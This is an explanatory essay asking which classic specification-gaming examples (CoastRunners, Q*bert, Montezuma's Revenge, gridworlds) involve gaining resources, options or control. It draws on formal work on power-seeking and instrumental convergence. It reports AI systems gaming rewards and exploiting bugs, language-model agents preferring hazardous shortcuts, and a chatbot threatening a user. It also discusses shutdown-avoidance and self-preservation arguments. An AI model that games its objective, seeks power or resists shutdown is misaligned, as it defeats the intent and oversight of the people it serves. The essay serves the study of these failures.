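# Which classic specification-gaming examples involve gaining resources, options or control

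## The lists of examples, and how to tell a gain in power from a gain in score

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal objective someone set for a system without achieving the outcome they intended. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. The post compares it to a student copying a classmate's homework and getting the marks without learning the material.

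In their first example from AI, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raises its bottom face and is easier than picking the block up and placing it on the other.

The Lego arm ends up with nothing it didn't have before, so it is no evidence about power, though people often cite cases like it as early signs that AI systems will seek power. It is good evidence that objectives are hard to write down. Some of the other famous cases look different, but identifying them requires a closer look at each case.

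Reward hacking is a near-synonym for specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, using two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is what the system optimises. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

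Çağatan and Zhao (2026) measured such a gap directly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They put language models into small text-based grid worlds without describing the task, and scored every run on both the reward the agent sees and a hidden reward that tracks safe behaviour. In one world the shorter path crosses a hazardous region, and every model they tested preferred that path whether or not a supervisor was present. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, out of a maximum of about 40 for each.

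### Where the examples come from

Most of the classic cases come from reinforcement learning or evolutionary search. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a game or a physics simulator. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, from a function the designers chose. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy, usually a neural network. Training repeats the task over many episodes, each lasting until the task ends or times out, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm learns little from a reward that arrives only at the finish, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, known as reward shaping, easily goes wrong. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving towards a goal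 and lost none for moving away from it, so it learned to ride in circles.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, such as robot controllers, copies them with random changes, and lets some leave more offspring than others. Which ones do so usually depends on a fitness function, an automatic measure such as how far a robot walks before it falls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also describes an open-ended kind of digital evolution with no fitness function. There the organisms compete for limited resources, such as the processor cycles they need to copy their own code, and whatever survives and reproduces spreads. This matters when looking for power-seeking, because in the open-ended kind a resource can be very close to being the objective itself.

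Neither process requires foresight in what it produces. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) writes that simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforced it because it scored well. So someone who writes that an agent in a classic example "sought" a resource can usually show at most that training or selection favoured policies that got it.

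### The two main collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published her list in April 2018 with 30 examples. She had merged several existing lists, including those of Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, put the entries into a common format, and added a form anyone can use to submit more. She checks whether each submission fits the definition and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising. By April 2020 the list had around 60 examples.

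Later copies differ a little. One that a third party stored in April 2024, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. A fuller copy on GitHub has 69 under the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a confusing label because the term properly refers to something else (discussed below). The fuller copy lacks two of the 62 entries and adds nine, six of them about language models. For most cases, it also gives the intended goal alongside the misspecified one. One of the nine added entries, titled "Power-seeking", is about larger language models and models trained on human feedback, which more often say they are willing to pursue subgoals like power. The entry does not describe a model gaining any power. There are also newer collections, and Çağatan and Zhao link to one.

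Lehman and colleagues went about it differently. They sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and selected from them, ending up with 32 anecdotes that represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The people behind each selected submission became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand, which is a real advantage over a spreadsheet of short summaries. The stories fell roughly into four categories:

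- misspecified fitness functions, where the measure and the experimenter's intention came apart
- unintended debugging, where evolution exploited a software or hardware bug that nobody knew about
- exceeded expectations, where it produced solutions better than the experimenter had thought possible
- convergence with biology, where it arrived at something strikingly like a solution found in nature.

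The misspecified fitness functions are clear cases of specification gaming. The bugs also count on the view of Krakovna and colleagues, who treat the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. On this view, a designer who wrongly assumes that the simulator simulates physics correctly has misspecified the task, even if the reward function is fine. The remaining two categories are mostly success stories. Of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, 14 name Lehman and colleagues as author or source, so a case that appears in both collections is often the same report.

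Neither collection is a systematic sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and then picked what they call the "greatest hits", while Krakovna's contributors send in examples they think are worth including. Nobody recorded the far larger number of training runs in which the agent did nothing odd, so we can't use the share of entries that involve resources or control to estimate how often gaming takes that form. The direction of the bias is also unclear. A seizure of control makes a better story than a badly chosen threshold, which should raise the share. But if an agent hoards ammunition in a game where hoarding is sensible play, no one will see it as gaming and submit it. The lists can establish that something has happened at least once and, together with the original report, how it happened.

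### Misbehaviour with and without power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses an invented case to distinguish misaligned behaviour from misaligned power-seeking. An AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but its objectives are flawed, and during certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. This is misaligned behaviour and could seriously harm the people in town B, but the system hasn't tried to get or keep power in the political sense. It would be doing so if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted when people tried to take control of the grid from it. Carlsmith reserves the term "misaligned power-seeking" for active efforts, arising from problems with the system's objectives, to gain or maintain power in ways the designers didn't intend.

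Carlsmith then argues that the two are connected. If a system plans, understands the world well enough to see what power would bring it, and pursues problematic objectives, we should by default expect some of its misbehaviour to include power-seeking, because power is useful for accomplishing nearly any objective. Carlsmith calls this instrumental convergence, where "instrumental" describes something an agent pursues because it helps to reach something else. The more outcomes an agent can still bring about, the more likely it is that one it prefers is among them, and Carlsmith remarks that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". The usual list of convergent goals, which goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. Carlsmith cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which learned to take control of blocks and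 ramps, as a rudimentary example from a real system.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has pointed out that if "power" just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then the claim that power is useful is true by definition and uninteresting. Carlsmith, however, treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, a version of the grid system might plan cleverly to supply only town A and never consider taking over anything else. Training might even produce such systems by default, since developers will penalise any grab for power that they notice. Carlsmith thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the planner would have to keep ignoring something useful that it is well placed to recognise.

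Another objection is that many intelligent humans don't seem very interested in power. Carlsmith replies that their interest depends on how hard power is to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though most don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company.

Whether power-seeking helps an agent depends on what the agent can do and what its surroundings offer, and an agent that can only move left, move right and jump can gain very little power. The general claim about power-seeking also concerns advanced planners, which the classic systems mostly weren't. A Lego-stacking arm that gains no resources is therefore not a counterexample. A simulated creature that evolves a way of getting extra energy supports a weaker but still interesting claim, that optimisation pressure alone can favour gaining a resource wherever the resource raises the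 score. It doesn't confirm the part of the general claim about planning.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Five questions separate a gain in power from a gain in score:

1. What did the system gain besides score?
2. Can it hold the gain and use it later, or does the gain widen what it can do?
3. Would the gain help with other goals?
4. Did the system gain it because it served the objective, or was it the very thing the designers rewarded?
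5. Is the behaviour gaming at all?

Many cases can be ruled out immediately because they are score-only exploits, which raise the agent's score without making it better able to do anything else. The Lego arm only got the block's bottom face higher. A hobbyist rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. This avoided some penalties but gave the robot no new resources, options or control.

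A gain in power can be a gain in resources, options or control. A resource is something an agent can hold and use later, such as lives, energy, tools, processor time or access to a system. Options are the outcomes the agent can still bring about. Control is the ability to decide what happens to objects, opponents or the test itself. In most reinforcement-learning tasks everything resets when the episode ends, so the agent can use what it gains only within that episode, which keeps the stakes small. Evolved organisms, however, can pass on a way of getting a resource to their offspring.

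One way to test whether a gain would help with other goals is to ask whether it would still be useful if the designers replaced the reward function with a new one halfway through the episode. Points from the old game would be useless, but a tool, a spare life or an extra hour of computing time would probably still help.

It is harder to establish why the system gained something, and this is where loose retellings most often go wrong. If designers reward an agent for each coin it collects, a large pile of coins shows only that training works. Collecting coins is instrumental only if the coins are a means to something else. Behaviour alone can also mislead about its cause. Çağatan and Zhao ran models in a grid world that tests whether an agent resists interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum. When the researchers read its reasoning, they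 found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it and, once shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The model had appeared willing to be switched off because of an accident, and it is just as easy to mistake an accident for an attempt to gain power.

Whether the behaviour is gaming depends on what the designers intended, and sometimes nobody can say exactly what that was. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, and the move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The researchers say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

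Goal misgeneralisation also falls outside specification gaming, which requires a faulty specification. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that learn to pursue an undesired goal even though the specification was correct. The fuller copy of Krakovna's list includes two episodes involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened one user and tried to convince another that a date in December 2022 was still in the future. Outsiders don't know what the chatbot's training rewarded, so they can't say whether either behaviour satisfied an objective.

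Carlsmith's grid example shows how to apply these questions. The system that sends electricity only to town A gains nothing beyond meeting its flawed objective. The version that breaks into other computers gains processing power, which it can keep for later use and which would help with almost any other goal. Nobody rewarded the system for having that processing power or intended the break-in.

Reward tampering is hard to classify with the same questions. Krakovna and colleagues use the term for an agent that manipulates the representation of its objective, for example by setting its own reward signal to a high value. The high value alone doesn't help the agent pursue any other goal, but control of the computer that stores it would help with many, and a real case might involve both.

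### Measuring options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea behind the question about other goals into a formula. A position gives an agent power, on their account, if the agent could do well from there under many different goals. They call the measure POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the state in question, meaning the agent's whole situation at that moment.
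- R is a reward function, which gives a number to every state, and R(s) is the reward for s itself.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ to the power t of its face value.
- V\*(s) is the highest total of discounted rewards that any policy can collect starting from s, if R is the reward function.
- E is an average over many reward functions, drawn at random from a probability distribution that somebody has to choose.

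Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward for being in its current state, whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Without it, the total would generally grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of n end states, where it then stays forever, and each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The best policy goes to the end state with the highest reward, M, and collects M at every step from then on. So V\*(s) − R(s) is γM + γ²M + γ³M + …, or γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves M, so POWER is the average value of M. The chance that all n rewards lie below x is x to the power n, so the average of the highest is n/(n + 1).

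In a hypothetical game of hide-and-seek, a seeker with a ramp can get over the walls and settle in any of three rooms, but without the ramp it can reach only one. Its POWER is 3/4 with the ramp and 1/2 without it, and the calculation doesn't depend on the seeker's goal. Each extra room adds less than the one before: the second adds 1/6, the third 1/12, and a fourth would add 1/20. An opponent who takes the ramp away lowers the seeker's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2, which gives a rough measure of that opponent's control over the seeker.

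POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the states it reaches, not just on how many it can reach. Turner and colleagues calculate it for a state where the agent can either stay put or step to one neighbouring state, from which it must come straight back. The result is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is one half. If the agent could stay in either state, the result would be 2/3.

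One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, more of it. Turner and colleagues prove that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make keeping options open optimal for most reward functions, and that these symmetries occur in many environments where something can shut the agent down or destroy it. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and they left the policies that real training produces to future work, so it doesn't predict what a half-trained agent in a video game will do. A state's POWER also depends on the chosen distribution of goals. For example, if the only goal is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

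Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, does not depend on goals. It measures how much an agent's choice of actions can influence the state it ends up in. In a deterministic world, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a given number of steps. The seeker who can reach three rooms has 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the seeker who can reach only one has 0. POWER and empowerment lead to the same conclusion about the ramp, but they can differ elsewhere, and Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives the more intuitive result in some of those situations. Neither is practical to calculate for a full physics simulator, so for the real examples they serve mainly as a guide to what to look for.

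Such measures would have limits even with perfect information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. With some idealisation, this supports the usual claims that staying alive normally keeps open whatever an agent could get by being destroyed, and that money or computing power can improve its chances at almost anything. But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, in every case, which of two positions such an agent is more likely to choose.

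The proof uses a choice between two options, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. One option lets the agent strike out any single outcome, leaving each of the other three with a chance of 1/3. The other lets it pick a favourite, which then has a chance of 1/2, while the rest get 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should strike out the disaster, since picking a favourite would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should pick that outcome as its favourite, which raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. We therefore can't say which option gives more power until we know something about the agent's goals. Tarsney adds that this problem shrinks for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt almost any agent, but no agent in a video game is in that position.

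Among the classic examples, the clearest gains in power are therefore those in which the agent gains something, such as a spare life, and gives up nothing. When it trades one ability for another, such as its freedom to move for a safe position, there may be no fact about whether it ended up with more power.

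## The boat that circled for points in CoastRunners

Perhaps the best-known entry on Krakovna's list is a boat race that the boat never finishes. It comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked there then. They had been training reinforcement-learning agents on the game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, and ahead of the other boats if possible, but players score by hitting targets along the route and aren't directly rewarded for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

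The agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

Later accounts change some details. In the conference speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) remembers a single high-score barrel in the centre of the course, and Amodei saying "I love this boat" because it explained the safety problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) call CoastRunners an Atari game, though OpenAI's screenshot shows a web game. These slips are harmless. The more important difference is in DeepMind's 2020 account,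 where Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting green blocks along the track as a shaping reward, which changed the optimal policy from racing to going in circles.

In OpenAI's account, however, nobody added extra reward to guide the agent, which learned only from the game's own points for targets. This fits how OpenAI's training platform handled web games in general. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), those games stored their data in too many different ways for the platform to read success directly from memory, so a neural network read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent as its reward.

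Clark and Amodei mistakenly treated the score as a stand-in for winning the race. If the target points had been a shaping reward, a bad hint added to a sound objective, Clark and Amodei could have fixed the problem by removing them. But the real agent had no other reward to learn from. This also affects the question of power, because the points were what the agent was supposed to collect, not a means to a further reward for finishing.

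### Why a loop can beat a race

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full race lasts 120 seconds and takes the boat past 60 targets worth 100 points each. A boat that hits them all earns 6,000 points. In the lagoon, three targets of the same value reappear every 5 seconds, so a circling boat earns 60 points per second, or 7,200 in the same 120 seconds, which is 20 percent more.

Now suppose the targets in the lagoon take 7.5 seconds to reappear, so that circling earns only 40 points per second. After 120 seconds the circling boat has 4,800 points and is behind. But if crossing the finish line stops the racer's score at 6,000, and the game lets the other boat keep circling, that boat draws level after 150 seconds and then pulls ahead. A bonus for finishing would only delay this. With a bonus of 10,000 points, the racer ends on 16,000, which the circling boat passes after 400 seconds. A loop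 can therefore win because it earns points faster than the race or because it lasts longer.

Both ways depend on a source of points that renews itself. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the lagoon had not been there. They conclude that designers can't judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment. They also report a similar loop in combat tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields, and one type of enemy unit regrows its shields over time. The agents learned to spare these units, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

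Two older stories follow the same pattern. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the other, which researchers often repeat, a soccer robot earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it to touch it as often as possible. The designers had added a shaping reward in both cases, so both fit DeepMind's description better than the boat does.

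### A shaping reward that loops can't exploit

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and worked out a form that avoids them. The designer first gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. In a race, this could be the distance the boat has covered along the course. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus F on top of its ordinary reward:

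F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonus is the change in potential, so the agent gains when it moves forward and loses the same amount when it moves back.

To see what a whole journey earns, take a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and discount each bonus according to when it arrives. The total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

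Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, leaving only the potentials at the two ends of the path. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the path is a loop, it ends where it began, so without discounting the bonuses add up to zero.

With discounting, the bonuses over an n-step lap add up to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), but this gives the agent no reason to circle. Over an unlimited run, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) on any route, as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If episodes can end, the designer should give every end state a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent could earn extra by stopping in one place rather than another.

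In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper of the same name, Klassen (2016) works through a small version of the bicycle problem. The bicycle can stand at any of four positions in a row, next to a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point for every ordinary move. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back. By repeating this forever, it can eventually earn more than the goal is worth. Klassen then gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still gains 2 points, but a move back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

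The general theorem is that adding a potential-based bonus does not change which policies are optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse result that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The bonus can still make learning much faster. Wiewiora (2011) proved that it has the same effect on certain learning algorithms as starting them with better guesses. These algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and an agent whose first estimates include the potentials makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the bonuses.

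But the theorem applies to any original objective, good or bad. If circling in the lagoon is the best policy for CoastRunners' own score, it would still be the best policy after a potential-based bonus for progress was added. OpenAI would first have had to replace the target points with a reward for finishing, and could then have added the bonus to speed up training. The remedies that OpenAI suggested also change where the objective comes from. For example, an agent could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of its races, or infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish.

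### Points or options?

CoastRunners looks like a score-only exploit, because after each lap the boat is back where it was, with more points but no new means of doing anything. The targets have reappeared, so it doesn't hold a stock of them. If someone changed the reward halfway through the race, a boat that had spent ten minutes in the lagoon would be no better placed than one that had just arrived. An extra life, like those a Q\*bert agent farmed, would leave it better placed.

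In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, one set of labels lists the CoastRunners case as a specification failure, while a machine classifier files it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The first label is more accurate because the agent's only goal was the score, which OpenAI had chosen.

A better argument for seeing some power-seeking here is that crossing the finish line may have ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer affect anything. By circling, the boat kept many options available. Keeping options counts as power-seeking, just as gaining them does, if the agent keeps them because they help with its objective.

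Formal work on power supports the first part of this argument. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the video game Pac-Man, with its usual rules of movement but without its usual score, and considers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. For most reward functions, such an agent does best not to die immediately, because it can't reach any other future after death. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) simplifies the choice to three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. If the agent is equally likely to rank the three endings in any order, it should go right two times out of three. The result also covers decision-makers that don't play perfectly, as long as changing their settings can redirect them from death to the other outcomes.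 A measure like POWER gives a low value to an end state for much the same reason.

These results describe what most goals would favour, which is useful when we can't tell what an agent's goal is. In CoastRunners we can tell, because the agent learned from one reward, and that reward explains where the boat went. A wish to keep options open would explain why the boat stayed away from the finish line, but not why it went to the lagoon, since drifting near the start would have avoided the finish just as well. Only the points explain why it chose a lagoon with three targets and timed its turn to hit them as they reappeared.

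*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes a simpler boat race modelled on CoastRunners, with no finish line. The agent moves around a circular track, earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and loses 1 point per step. Each episode lasts 100 steps, whatever the agent does. A separate measure, hidden from the agent, counts how far it has travelled clockwise. The agent can cheat by stepping on and off a single arrow tile, which earns as many points as driving around the track properly.

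*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a text version for language models with a limit of 20 steps. Four arrow tiles alternate with four plain ones, so the agent can enter an arrow tile on every second step either by driving around or by moving back and forth. Either way, it earns 30 points for ten arrow tiles and loses 20 for the steps, leaving 10.

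The shuffling agent isn't avoiding an ending, because the clock stops it and the honest driver at the same moment. But the gridworld is weaker evidence than it might seem, because cheating there only scores as well as honest driving, whereas in CoastRunners it scored higher. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on their environments, and in problems of this type both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measures. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) altered a trained agent's network in ways that barely affect its performance, and uncovered a reward-hacking strategy in one of these gridworlds. An agent can evidently end up gaming its reward even when there is no finish line to avoid.

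OpenAI didn't say in its post how the episodes ended, so it's unclear whether the finish line played any part in the original case. OpenAI documented that Universe environments generally sent a signal when an episode was over, and the browser then reset, but the signal could have come at the finish line, after a time limit, or at whichever came first. Clark later recalled that the boat circled "in perpetuity", which suggests a long run but doesn't settle the question. The 20 percent advantage doesn't settle it either, because OpenAI published scores but no times.

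If the lagoon gave points faster than the race, as in the first invented example, the boat had reason to stay there even if scoring would have continued after the finish. If it gave them more slowly, as in the second, the boat scored more by staying only because finishing would have ended its scoring. Staying in the race would then have been instrumental in a very thin sense, since the boat would only have kept what it already had at the start, in order to get more points from the same three targets. The score-only verdict is therefore fairly safe, though the argument about endings can't be ruled out completely. A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the boat return to the course after it crosses the line, with the score still running, and testing whether the agent still prefers the lagoon.

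## Video-game agents that farmed lives, reused keys and paused to avoid losing

The CoastRunners boat could collect only points. In many older video games, players can also collect spare lives, keys and temporary powers to use later, so these games are a better place to look for gains in resources. One well-known candidate is an agent that supposedly farmed extra lives in the Atari game Q\*bert.

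In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a basic evolution strategy, a form of evolutionary search from the 1970s, could compete with newer methods on eight Atari games. Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that took in the last few screens and chose a joystick movement. In each round, the computer made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, let each play one episode, and ranked them by score. It then moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. The researchers trained three networks per game and tested each one 30 times, with a short random delay at the start to vary the conditions.

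Only the score decided which copies counted, so a spare life could matter only by leading to more points. The researchers let episodes continue after a death, up to a limit of 25,000 steps, to allow strategies that span several lives.

### Did the Q\*bert agent earn extra lives?

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while a snake called Coily gives chase. The next round begins once every cube has changed. One of the evolved agents scored a few points and then, instead of finishing the first pyramid, waited until the snake was right next to it and jumped off the edge. The snake followed and died, and the agent kept repeating this.

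Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent lost a life with each jump, but that killing the enemy gave it enough points to gain a life back. If so, the agent was replenishing a resource that would help with almost any goal in the game. Nobody rewarded it for having spare lives, and the game's designers surely didn't intend this way of getting them. The agent would only have kept its number of lives steady, but this would still be one of the clearest classic examples of gaining a resource.

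Lehman and colleagues give a different account, in which the game for some reason doesn't count the jump as a death, so the agent has no life to win back. It ends each cycle with as many lives as before and a higher score, so exploiting the bug gains it only points. Chrabaszcz and Hutter helped write that account, and the three researchers later revised their own paper to match it.

The game's rules support the correction. According to Atari's *Q\*bert* manual from 1987, players get one extra life after the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that. Luring Coily off the pyramid earns 500 points, but points don't earn extra lives. Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988) gives the same rule. An agent that never finishes the first pyramid therefore can't earn extra lives. Since players start with only four, it would soon have run out if it had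 lost one with every jump.

Players already knew about the bug. Atari Compendium, a website that collects bugs in old games, credits Tom E. Swingle with finding that a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, doesn't lose a life. Repeating the jump about 200 times, at 500 points each, can push the score past 100,000, where the counter resets to zero, without the player leaving the first pyramid. The evolved agent used a similar trick but jumped off to the left.

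So the agent almost certainly farmed points rather than lives. The 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, still has the extra-life version, which makes the case look like better evidence of resource-gathering than it is.

### A million points, and an agent that became invincible

In the second Q\*bert solution, which didn't involve lives, the agent finished the first pyramid and then jumped around, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the second round, but the platforms started blinking and the score rose to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reported that Warren Davis, who designed the original arcade game, said it "certainly doesn't look right". Davis hadn't worked on the Atari version and couldn't say much about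 it.

The trick gained the agent only points, and it was unreliable. The same network got a low score in 22 of the 30 test runs. The average over all 30 was 263,242, about what eight runs near a million would produce on their own. Timing may explain the failures. According to Atari Compendium, a slight pause before the first jump after completing the round determines whether the blinking continues or a red Coily appears and the next round begins as usual. The random delays at the start of each test could easily have upset this sequence.

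The same researchers did see an agent gain a resource in the game Alien. It picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them for points as they arrived. Invincibility lasts for a while and would help with many other goals, such as crossing the maze safely. The agent seems to have used it mainly to get points for the kills, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't mention whether the item itself earned points.

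But picking up and using a power-up that the game provides for players is ordinary play, and *Specification Gaming Examples* has no entry for the Alien agent's use of one. The researchers did remark that their agents sometimes pursued large rewards at the expense of a game's main objective, so the way the Alien agent spent its time may have involved a little gaming. The agent also couldn't tell when the invincibility it had gained ran out.

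In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs of the same search ended with an agent that dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died because it didn't respond to its falling oxygen supply. More oxygen would have let it score for longer, but the search got stuck on an easy way to get some points and never discovered how to get more oxygen.

### The key and the treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

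Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. Rewards are rare, which makes it hard for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes an agent that overcame this difficulty by practising from carefully chosen points in a recording of one human game. With the game's score as its reward, the agent reached 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

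Nearly nine minutes into the agent's game, a key reappears, and the agent uses it to take a different route from the human player's. In notes accompanying its code, OpenAI described this as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", the program that imitates the old console. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes the case but adds that the key's return may be intentional. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, the paper that followed in December 2018, says the key comes back after enough time has passed, a feature of the game that the researchers hadn't known about.

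A second key is a real gain because the agent can carry it and open doors that would otherwise stay shut. But if the game is meant to return the key, using it isn't specification gaming. The game gives points for picking up items and opening doors, so training partly rewarded getting the key itself. The agent also hadn't learned to look for keys in general. Much of its play copied the recording, and its average score fell to about 10,000 when the researchers added randomness to its actions.

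The other entry from this game involves Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers situations it has reached, returns to them and explores further from there. At the end of a level, the player enters a treasure room and should then move on to the next level. The agent could stay in the room indefinitely and collect unlimited points by performing a particular sequence of actions. The paper *Go-Explore* (2019) identifies this as a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse". As in the CoastRunners lagoon, the agent gained points but nothing it could use elsewhere. If anything, it had fewer options than a player who went on to the next level.

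A later version of Go-Explore spent lives instead of hoarding them. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), losing a life carried no penalty, so the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the emulator stops a player with no spare lives from leaving that room for the next level.

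### Why most goals would favour leaving the first room

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to argue that many kinds of decision-maker tend to keep their options open, which these agents might seem to contradict. As in their Pac-Man example, the argument requires that changing an agent's settings can redirect it to other outcomes, which they call retargetability. In reinforcement learning, the relevant setting is the reward function.

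The argument begins with the first move, when the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that it always takes the action with the highest reward, and that no two rewards are equal. If we shuffle the five rewards among the actions in every possible way, "down" has the highest reward in one-fifth of the cases, so four times as many shuffles lead the agent to do something else. The general theorem works in the same way. If every setting that favours outcomes in set A can be turned into n different settings that favour set B, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

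The more interesting application is to the agent's final screen, after 1,000 steps. Many more final screens are possible if the agent has left the first room, because it may be in a different room or have a different combination of items and points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 final screens are possible inside the room and 1,000 are possible only after leaving it. Then at least 100 times as many shuffled reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli count leaving as power-seeking because it gives the agent access to more outcomes.

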